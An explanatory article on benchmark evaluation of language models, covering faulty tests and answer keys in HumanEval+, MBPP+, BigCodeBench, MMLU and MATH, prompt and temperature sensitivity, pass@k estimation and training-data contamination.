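HumanEval's item 58 asks for the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorts the common elements and then converts them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The original tests missed the bug because their correct answers include [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and small sets of numbers like these happen to come out in ascending order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

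*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvalPlus, a five-step method for finding such bugs automatically.

1. A language model proposes inputs. ChatGPT receives the item's reference program, some existing test inputs and a request for inputs that might expose bugs. Three prompts produce about 30 of these seed inputs per item.
2. Ordinary software makes about 1,000 more inputs by changing the seeds. The changes depend on the type of data, which is why Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation. The software adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, and it removes, repeats or replaces an element of a list or a piece of text. It could turn the list 6, 8, 1 into 6, 8, 8, 1, for example. This is much faster and cheaper than asking ChatGPT for every input.
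3. Input contracts remove invalid inputs. A contract is a condition that every input must meet, such as $n > 0$ for a function that is only meant for positive numbers. Without contracts, a program could fail on an input that the description does not cover. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 items.
4. EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference program on each input and compares the outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected outputs, but any bug in the reference program becomes a bug in the grader.
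5. An optional last step reduces the test suite. It looks for a small set of tests that still runs every branch of the code that the full suite runs, and that still catches the same artificial bugs and the same wrong programs by other models. This cut the average from 764.1 tests per item to 16.1. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small suite and 76.2% on the full one.

Because the fourth step depends on the reference programs, Liu and colleagues rewrote all of those in HumanEval. They found that 18 of the originals, about 11% of the benchmark, were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. In item 124, which checks whether a date is valid, a missing pair of brackets makes the reference program apply the 30-day limit to every month, so it rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests revealed this error.

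The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per item, up from 9.6. The paper tested 26 models, and almost all of their scores fell. The table shows scores for five of the models, with one attempt per item at temperature zero. The last column is calculated from these scores, assuming that HumanEval+ verdicts are correct.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
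|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 116 (7%) |

The last column is an estimate of $a$, and it varies widely between models. Half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed the original tests, probably because a strong model's remaining bugs tend to be subtle. These differences also changed the ranking. ChatGPT had tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beaten Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but it scored below both on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama led ChatGPT by six items and WizardCoder-CodeLlama led it by only two, which is too few to settle which model is better.

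These results are from 2023, for models no longer considered strong, but the gap persists in newer models. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3 32B, an open model, scored 87.2% on HumanEval and 80.5% on HumanEval+. Two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scored 78.7% on the original tests, but 70.1% and 71.3% respectively on the extended ones.

### MBPP+

The EvalPlus project also extended MBPP, adding an average of 104 tests per item to the original three, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some MBPP items also have wrong tests or descriptions that allow several reasonable readings, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) points out. *MHPP* (2024) attributes 18.82% of the errors it examined on MBPP to the quality of the items.

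The first version of MBPP+ had 399 items. In April 2024, according to its change log, EvalPlus removed 21 of them because the original tests were wrong, and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points. The change log also lists better reference programs for three more items in June 2024. MBPP+ scores from before April 2024 are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

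*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) identified 28 further items with probable faults. On these items, every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones, no matter which model had written it. A faulty reference program is a more likely explanation than a bug common to every model. On another 29 items, programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones. Removing these items did not significantly change the paper's results.

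Extra tests also can't fix a vague problem description. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, found that descriptions often don't specify what the hidden tests require. A program can then fail because the model chose a different reasonable reading.

### Tests for contest problems

Contest organisers write their own tests, but benchmark builders can't always obtain them. For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues used the contest sites' tests when they could get them. Otherwise they had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs, an approach related to the first step of EvalPlus.

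Generated tests can reduce the number of wrong programs that pass but increase the number of correct programs that fail. The builders of CodeContests, an older collection, made new inputs by changing existing ones and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it. Together with some filtering, this cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the collection's own correct programs through its tests and found that some of them failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some of these 35 problems have several valid answers, and some of the changed inputs were malformed, so correct programs handled them differently.

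LiveCodeBench's filter for problems with several valid answers missed eleven that the benchmark lists as known errors and four more that *GVS5H* (2026) found. On these problems, the grader can fail programs that the contest would have accepted. *GVS5H* also found that the harness mishandled one standard way of writing output. Which correction made the bigger difference depended on the model, so an evaluator could not account for either fault by subtracting the same amount from every score.

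The number of tests matters for hard problems too. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the international university contest, with an average of about 32 tests each. All the models scored lower as they were graded with more of these tests, including the study's two highest scorers, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even an official test suite misses some bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), tests written by coding agents exposed 589 wrong programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. The agents' tests are better as an addition to the official suite than as a replacement. AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6% of the programs it had rejected for faulty logic, while the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%.

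*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug that a benchmark's tests missed. The task is to repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list, score the difference between them, and find the highest possible total. Two programs passed all the tests, but on the new list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned 159 and the other 167. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. The second program reached 167 only because it did not properly enforce the rule that paired numbers must be neighbours.

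### Faults in BigCodeBench

A grader can fail in more ways when items call libraries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviewed all 1,140 BigCodeBench items to produce a corrected version, BigCodeBench+. The automated part of the review flagged 646 items (57%), many for more than one fault.

| Fault | Times flagged |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
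| A test crashes or requires something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept a trivial or dummy program | 243 |
| The description contradicts itself or misstates the input or output | 72 |
| The description gives away details of the solution | 6 |

Item 258 requires the program to read a constant called DATA, but the test file never defines it, so every program that follows the description crashes. This lowers all scores by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Item 120 is more harmful. It requires a series as long as the number of days between two dates, counting both dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes 10 days, but the test expects 9, so a careless model may get the point that a careful one loses. Item 939 requires three files in one folder to end up with the same name, "txt", which no file system allows.

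A grader can also stop working correctly when the websites or software it depends on change. One BigCodeBench test uses a web address that now returns an error. Another fails correct charts under some newer versions of the plotting library, so the same program can pass on one computer and fail on another.

The 57% figure is a rough count because language models raised the flags. Elasky and colleagues compared those verdicts with a stronger model's on only five items. They also checked the review against ten of the most-discussed fault reports on the benchmark's public issue tracker. The review had flagged nine of the ten without access to the reports. They changed 768 items, including 122 that the automated review had passed, and excluded four whose descriptions they could not repair without changing the problem.

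### What happens to scores after a repair

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such repairs on a new benchmark of 185 Python tasks. A co-author who had not written the tasks looked for wrong reference programs, unstated requirements and wrong programs that the tests would accept. Among the first 138 tasks, 59 had weak tests and 28 had tests that required something the description did not state.

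The team then graded 1,890 stored programs twice, once with the old tests and once with the repaired ones. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), of which 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points. A stable average across models is therefore no evidence that a grader is sound. The models had written these programs from the repaired descriptions, which may exaggerate how many correct programs the old tests would have rejected in normal use.

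CodeAssay also uses mutation testing, which checks a test suite without any model's answers. Software makes many copies of a reference program, each with one small change such as "<" in place of "≤", and counts how many copies the tests reject. People had carefully audited CodeAssay's tests, which still missed hundreds of small bugs. The complete suites caught 82.6% of 4,008 altered programs, and the hidden tests that decide the grade caught 74.8%. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because some altered programs may behave exactly like the original, and no test could catch those.

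### Tests in the prompt

A model can fit its program to any test it sees, so passing a visible test is weaker evidence than passing a hidden one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that showing models the tests roughly doubled pass rates on BigCodeBench-Hard. Microsoft's Phi-4 even had its best result, 56.8%, when it could see the tests but the prompt told it not to use them.

Copying expected outputs doesn't explain all of the gain. When the prompt included only about half of the tests, Phi-4's pass@1 still rose from 23.6% to 42.6%, even though its programs also had to pass the tests it hadn't seen. The visible tests probably clarified some of BigCodeBench's many ambiguous descriptions.

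CodeAssay assigns tests alternately to a public group and a hidden group. The model sees the public tests and gets one chance to repair a program that fails them, but only the hidden tests count toward the score. This stops the model from fitting its program to the tests that decide its grade. The score includes the repair, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary pass@1.

### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

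*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 in total. The experts first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether none, one or several of the options were right. If exactly one was right, they compared it with the key. They also checked the original source where they could find it. In five error-prone subjects, agreement among three annotators on which questions were faulty ranged from 0.64 for Human Sexuality to 1.0 for Formal Logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

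More than 9% of the checked questions had a fault. Adjusted for the sampling by subject, the estimate for the whole of MMLU is 6.49%. The faults are very unevenly distributed:

- In Virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, and about three in ten had the wrong answer in the key.
- In Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry, the share was over 20%. Some chemistry questions had lost option D because a line of the question had become option A.
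- In eight other subjects, including Professional Law, Formal Logic and Business Ethics, it was over 10%. One logic question treats $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as right and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although they mean the same thing.

Removing the faulty questions greatly raised Virology scores. Llama 3.1 405B went from 57% to 93%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 60% to 91%. Gema and colleagues report that the Llama model rose from 16th place to first, but the first ranking covers many more models than the second, which has only ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. With 43 questions left, the top score of 93% represents 40 right answers and the bottom score of 86% represents 37. The rise in scores is reliable, but the new order depends on very few questions.

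Some of the published changes must have a cause other than the removal of questions. GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and removing questions could cause a drop that large only if most of them were removed. A fault in how the harness parsed the answers seems more likely.

Wrong keys do the most damage near the ceiling. Suppose that a share $w$ of the questions have a wrong key, and that a model with true accuracy $p$ chooses at random among the three wrong options whenever it makes a mistake. Its expected score is

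$$s = (1-w)p + w\,\frac{1-p}{3}.$$

The table uses $w = 6.49\%$.

| True accuracy | Score | Share of recorded errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.8% | 6% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 37% |
| 98% | 91.7% | 76% |
| 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

The faulty key matters little for a mediocre model, but it causes three quarters of the recorded errors of a model that is right 98% of the time, so reading those errors would reveal little about the model's weaknesses. The top MMLU score on CodeSOTA, 92.4%, is close to the 93.5% that a perfect model would get in this example. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a model can still pick the expected answer to a badly worded question.

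### Equivalent answers in MATH

Even when the answer key is correct, the MATH grader can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. The code that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the benchmark cleans up the formatting of the model's answer and the key, then compares them as text. It treats 0.5 as equal to 1/2 but has no such rule for other decimals, so a model that answers 0.25 fails if the key has 1/4. A model that answers $\sqrt{2}/2$ also fails if the key has $1/\sqrt{2}$.

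Other graders use algebra software, which subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the result is zero. This recognises many more right answers, but it can also accept wrong ones. If the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 2/4 should fail, but it passes because it equals 1/2. A grader that allows for rounding may accept 0.33 for 1/3, and one that ignores units accepts 5 metres for 5 centimetres. Notation can also be ambiguous, since (1, 2) may mean a point or the interval between 1 and 2. Some evaluators use a language model to decide whether two answers match, which handles unusual wording better, but the model makes mistakes of its own.

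Differences in how models format their answers can look like differences in ability. Suppose two models each solve 480 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, but one writes ten of its correct answers in a form the grader doesn't recognise. The models score 96% and 94%. That two-point gap is ten times the 0.2-point gap between adjacent models at the top of Vals AI's January 2026 list.

### Checking a grader before using it

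The quickest check is to grade answers already known to be right or wrong. Every reference program should pass, and an empty function should fail every item. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) shows why both checks are necessary. A version of MBPP released with an earlier study defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed all 533 copies of the reference programs and also 252 programs with deliberate bugs. When Farrag made the tests run, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 copies of the reference programs failed.

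After that, someone has to read a sample of each model's answers, including some that passed. Let $s$ be the observed pass rate, $f$ the share of passes that turn out to be wrong, and $m$ the share of failures that turn out to be right. The true rate is then

$$p = s(1-f) + (1-s)m.$$

If a model scored 68%, and the reader finds 2 wrong answers among 50 passes and 5 right ones among 50 failures, the estimated true pass rate is 0.68 × 0.96 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 68.5%. Each model needs its own sample because the error rates can differ as much as they did between GPT-4 and StarCoder. It also helps if the reader doesn't know which model wrote an answer. Checking 50 passes and 50 failures gives only a rough correction, but it is enough to find a grader that is badly wrong.

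Reading answers is most productive where the grader and a strong model disagree. Farrag asked six models to review 1,036 short programs, of which 424 had passed the strongest public tests available and 612 had failed them. When the models rejected a program labelled correct, closer inspection often showed that they were right. In the audited set, 79 programs had defects, 29 of them only at extreme numbers. With the simplest prompt, the models had appeared to reject 10.6% of correct programs, but the figure fell to 3.7% after Farrag corrected the labels.

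## Sampling the model and computing the pass rate

Once the grader works, the evaluator chooses the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it, how the harness extracts an answer, the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts. A pass rate applies only to one combination of these settings. Another reasonable combination can change a model's score, and sometimes which model scores highest.

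### Option order, labels and scoring method

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice items. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on MMLU. Reordering the options, replacing the letters with unusual symbols or changing the scoring method moved some models by up to eight places. Deliberately making option A the correct answer to every question had an even larger effect, raising Llama 2 7B from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%. When every correct answer was D, it scored 23.4%. Smaller edits, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left more than 90% of model pairs in the same order.

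A harness can score a multiple-choice question by reading the letter in the model's reply, comparing the probabilities of the four letters, or comparing the probabilities of the option texts, which are usually adjusted for length.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 items from MMLU and three similar benchmarks, using 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the combination. It beat Qwen3 14B when the prompt labelled the options with letters, but lost to it when the same prompt used digits, whatever the order of the options. Mixtral 8x7B ranked eleventh when the harness read the letter in the reply, but was in the top two when it compared the probabilities of the option texts.

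Changing the scoring method affected the results most. On average, the models got 60% of the items right under all six option orders, 40% under all four prompt formats and 31% under all three scoring settings. But Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies that the harness could not parse, so some of the lost points may have nothing to do with knowledge.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tried 12 prompts on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the harness compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the written replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across prompts, raising the average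 correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as consistent as the judge's.

The study's own check by human annotators limits its conclusion. Only 68% of 50 MATH questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts, and on GPQA Diamond the share was 52%. The average stayed steady because gains on some items offset losses on others. An evaluator who uses a tolerant grader on written replies can therefore trust the average more than the older studies suggest, but not the verdict on a single item from a single prompt. Running two or three prompt formats is an easy precaution, and if the leading models change places between formats, the results do not support naming a winner.

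### Worked examples

Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give. Their content may matter less than their layout. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the usual MMLU examples with trivial ones, or with examples from other subjects, the ranking of models changed little.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character separating the examples in the prompt. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. Changing the character could put any of the models in the lead. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3%, so most characters lowered its score far less than "?" did. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14 points. A line break, which many harnesses already use, worked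 well without being named.

Evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to the prompt is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity on MMLU falls as models in a series get larger, and falls substantially when the prompt includes one example instead of none. But Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was as sensitive to the separator as the 8B version.

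### Unclear and reworded items

Changing a task's description is a bigger intervention than changing its layout. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to make the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and human reviewers checked the results. One MBPP item asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version omits the word "triangular", and a model wrote a function that expects the base area as an input. The table shows pass@1 for two of the seven models.

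| Description | Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 75.6% | 50.3% | 43.8% |
| Incomplete | 61.1% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Ambiguous | 56.1% | 41.5% | 32.8% | 28.0% |
| Contradictory | 8.5% | 8.5% | 14.7% | 26.7% |

The tests still checked the original task, so a program that correctly followed the altered description could still fail. The drops therefore measure how much the models rely on a complete description, rather than how well they handle different wording. On the version of MBPP with contradictory descriptions, the smaller model even overtook the larger one.

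Rewording that keeps the meaning has milder effects on average. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions lowered scores but largely preserved the ranking of models. There are some exceptions in mathematics. In *FormInv* (2026), Thomas and Thomas asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. When they swapped the sides of a comparison, for example from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of the items and GPT-4o on none. When they replaced a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors", GPT-4o did worse, failing on 10% compared with Sonnet's 6%. These percentages are rough because some of the groups contain only about two dozen items.

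The difference between DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is much clearer. All nine models got 43 of the theorems right in their original wording. Of those 43, DeepSeek V3 got 2 wrong in at least one rewording, and Haiku got 18 wrong. Thomas and Thomas then sampled each item eight times and found that nearly all of Haiku's reversals persisted, so chance cannot explain them.

A paraphrase can also be wrong. Thomas and Thomas found four faulty paraphrases in MathCheck, an earlier benchmark with 129 groups of reworded problems. When these were removed, GPT-4o fell from second place to last place among four models, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty versions. Anyone who rewords items to test robustness or look for leaked questions should have someone check the new wording before counting a changed answer as the model's mistake.

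### Temperature

Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software picks each token. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's attempts more varied. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. Chen and colleagues found that for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 was best for one attempt and 0.8 was best for 100 attempts, where variety helps because only one attempt has to succeed.

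Studies disagree about how temperature affects pass@1. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics and found that scores differed by up to 15 points across temperatures from 0 to 1. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found almost no difference in average accuracy for Qwen3 4B on five benchmarks. They made 1,024 attempts per item at each temperature above zero, so chance had little effect on their averages. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, so chance could account for part of the variation they found. Some models may also be unusually sensitive to temperature. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) found that most models performed steadily between 0.3 and 1.0,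 but some of the Qwen2.5-Math models did not.

Using the same temperature for every model may be impossible. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the evaluators requested 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano accept only 1.0. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, uses the developers' recommended temperatures, which are 1.0 for the GPT and Gemini models and 0.6 for the rest. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and then keeping it for all tasks. The search should use separate items, because picking the best of several scores on the test itself tends to select one raised by chance.

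### Reasoning budget, tools and computers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator can usually limit its length or choose an effort level such as low, medium or high. If the model reaches the limit before answering, the harness records a failure. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores, especially on problems that need long solutions. The published evaluations they surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A tight limit lowers the score of a model that reasons at length more than that of one that answers briefly, so a shared limit may be unfair. Counting the replies that reached the limit shows whether it affected the comparison.

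Tools can change what an item measures. A model that can run Python can avoid arithmetic errors on MATH, and on a coding benchmark it can test its program before submitting it. With web search, it may find the published answer. Scores with and without tools therefore belong in separate columns, even when the items and the grader are the same.

The software and hardware that run the model also affect its score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models with identical settings on five computer clusters, and one small model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% in one evaluation framework and 17.7% in a second. The difference is four answers out of 90 (three runs of 30 problems), so it could easily be chance.

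To repeat a result, other evaluators need the following information.

| Choice | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, including any system prompt and the markers around the user's message; order and labels of the options |
| Worked examples | Their number, text, order and separator |
| Answer extraction | Whether the harness reads the reply or compares probabilities; the code; the share of unreadable replies |
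| Temperature | The value requested and the value applied; any other limit on token choice; random seeds |
| Reasoning | Effort level, token limit and number of replies that reached it |
| Tools | Each tool, its version, its limits and whether it has internet access |
| Attempts | Number per item and the rule for combining them |
| Model and computer | Exact model version, provider, framework and hardware |

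An evaluation report should list the sampling settings rather than say "default settings", because a provider can change its defaults. The model's stored replies are even more useful than this list, since other evaluators can regrade them without paying to run the model.

### Estimating pass@k

Repeated attempts reduce the effect of chance on a pass@1 score, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Evaluators can use the same attempts to estimate pass@k. If a model has a chance $p$ of passing an item on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the true pass@k for that item is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator does not know $p$, but has $n$ recorded attempts, of which $c$ passed.

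Now imagine drawing $k$ of those $n$ attempts at random, without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one pass is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Chen and colleagues use this estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole run equals the true value. This is because, before the run, any given group of $k$ attempts has probability $(1-p)^k$ of containing only failures, so the expected share of such groups is also $(1-p)^k$.

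With 10 attempts, 3 passes and $k=5$, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures:

$$1-\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1-\frac{21}{252} = 0.917.$$

Replacing $p$ with the observed pass rate $c/n$ gives $1-0.7^5 = 0.832$, which is 8 points lower. This is equivalent to sampling the attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

The shortcut's estimate is too low on average, as a small example shows. Suppose $p$ is one half, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and the evaluator estimates it from two attempts.

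| Passes | Probability | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The estimator needs at least $k$ attempts per item, and it gives 1 whenever there are fewer than $k$ failures. For $k=1$ it reduces to $c/n$. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per item for values of $k$ up to 100. Such large binomial coefficients can cause numerical errors, so they multiply simple fractions instead:

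$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right).$$

In the example, this is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, the chance that all five attempts fail.

### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the estimates for its items. The evaluator has to calculate it item by item because it can't be derived from the overall pass@1. For example, suppose one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, while another solves every item half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the second has a higher pass@5.

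| Measure | What counts as success | Half the items always solved | Every item solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt is right | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | At least one of five is right | 50% | 97% |
| Majority of five | At least three of five are right | 50% | 50% |
| All five | Every attempt is right | 50% | 3% |

These models are the two extremes. For a given pass@1, pass@k can never be lower than pass@1 or higher than $1-(1-\text{pass@1})^k$.

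Real models can differ in this way too. DeepScaleR is a small model that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that on the 2024 AIME it beat the model it started from by 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.6 points at pass@5. For S1.1-7B, which its developers trained on written solutions, the gain grew from 5.7 points at pass@1 to 10.9 at pass@5. The exact figures are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but a table showing only pass@1 would make DeepScaleR's gain look larger than S1.1-7B's.

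### Choosing a measure

Pass@1 suits a user who takes the first answer, as most people do with a chatbot. Pass@k is appropriate when attempts take little compute and a reliable check, such as a thorough test suite or a proof checker, can identify a correct one. Without such a check, much of the benefit of extra attempts is lost. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts passed for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt with the highest average token probability, 44.5% of the problems were solved.

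Majority voting needs no checker, but it does need answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers or option letters. The most common answer wins, even without an absolute majority. A correct answer that appears in 40% of attempts will usually win if the other attempts scatter over many values, but will usually lose if they all share the same mistake. Programs are harder to vote on because two correct ones rarely have the same text.

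The probability of passing all $k$ attempts is the right measure when a model must do a job repeatedly and nobody checks each result, as with software that files invoices overnight. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. The unbiased estimator of this probability is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, by the same reasoning as for pass@k.

### The dispute over large values of k

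Supporters of pass@k argue that an average hides rare successes. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, a problem that a model solves twice in 1,024 attempts adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average score but 3.3 percentage points to pass@1,024. Qwen3 4B solved 18 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6. Wu and colleagues pooled its attempts at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and counted 22 solved problems.

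Such rare successes are weak evidence about any one temperature. In one example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9. A model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 would fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in seven. Wu and colleagues have better evidence from a longer run, in which 13,312 attempts at a single temperature produced no further valid solutions.

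That longer run also illustrates the main objection. It produced more correct final answers, but when Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning, the additional successes turned out to be guesses. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a four-option item, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Weak test suites cause the same problem in code. If 2% of a model's wrong programs pass the tests, an item that it cannot solve has an 87% chance of counting as solved within 100 attempts.

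The objection matters in a debate about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. According to Wu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argue that the original model can match or even overtake the trained one given enough attempts, which would mean that training mainly made existing successes more frequent. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the successes the original model reaches only after many attempts are guesses, and that the trained model stays ahead once these are filtered out. In Wu and colleagues' own test, more attempts at one temperature narrowed the gap without closing it, but the original model matched the trained one when it made attempts at many temperatures.

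Pass@k at a large $k$ can show that a model sometimes reaches a solution, provided someone has checked that the solution is real. It is a poor guide to what a user will get from one attempt, so a report should always give pass@1 alongside it.

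## Checking whether the model has seen the items

A sound grader and repeated attempts give an accurate pass rate for the items in a benchmark. That rate can still overstate how well the model would do on new items if its training data included the benchmark items or close variants of them. Several kinds of training text can cause this.

| What the training data contain | Example | How it raises the score |
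|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | A web page with a MATH problem and its answer | The model can recall the answer |
| Reworded or equivalent items | A tutorial that solves the same small task as an MBPP item | The model learns a method that solves the item, and perhaps similar items |
| Solutions without the question | A code repository that already contains the repair a benchmark asks for | The model can reproduce the solution |
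| Practice on the format | Thousands of other four-option exam questions | The model gets better at this type of question without seeing any of the test items |

Developers can miss verbatim copies of test items even when they look for them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in one of the model's reinforcement learning datasets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

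The same search found at least one equivalent for every MBPP item. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. For example, one item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently worded function that does the same. Flattening a list is a common exercise, so one could also call this example an ordinary part of learning Python. It is more useful to ask whether such examples improve a model's programming in general or only its MBPP score.

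When a benchmark is built from real software, a model may have seen the solution to an item in training without seeing the question. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks in which a model must repair a bug in an open-source project. More than 85% of the source projects are in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training. Model developers prefer to train on recent versions of a project, and for more than half of the items the recent version still contains the human programmer's repair.

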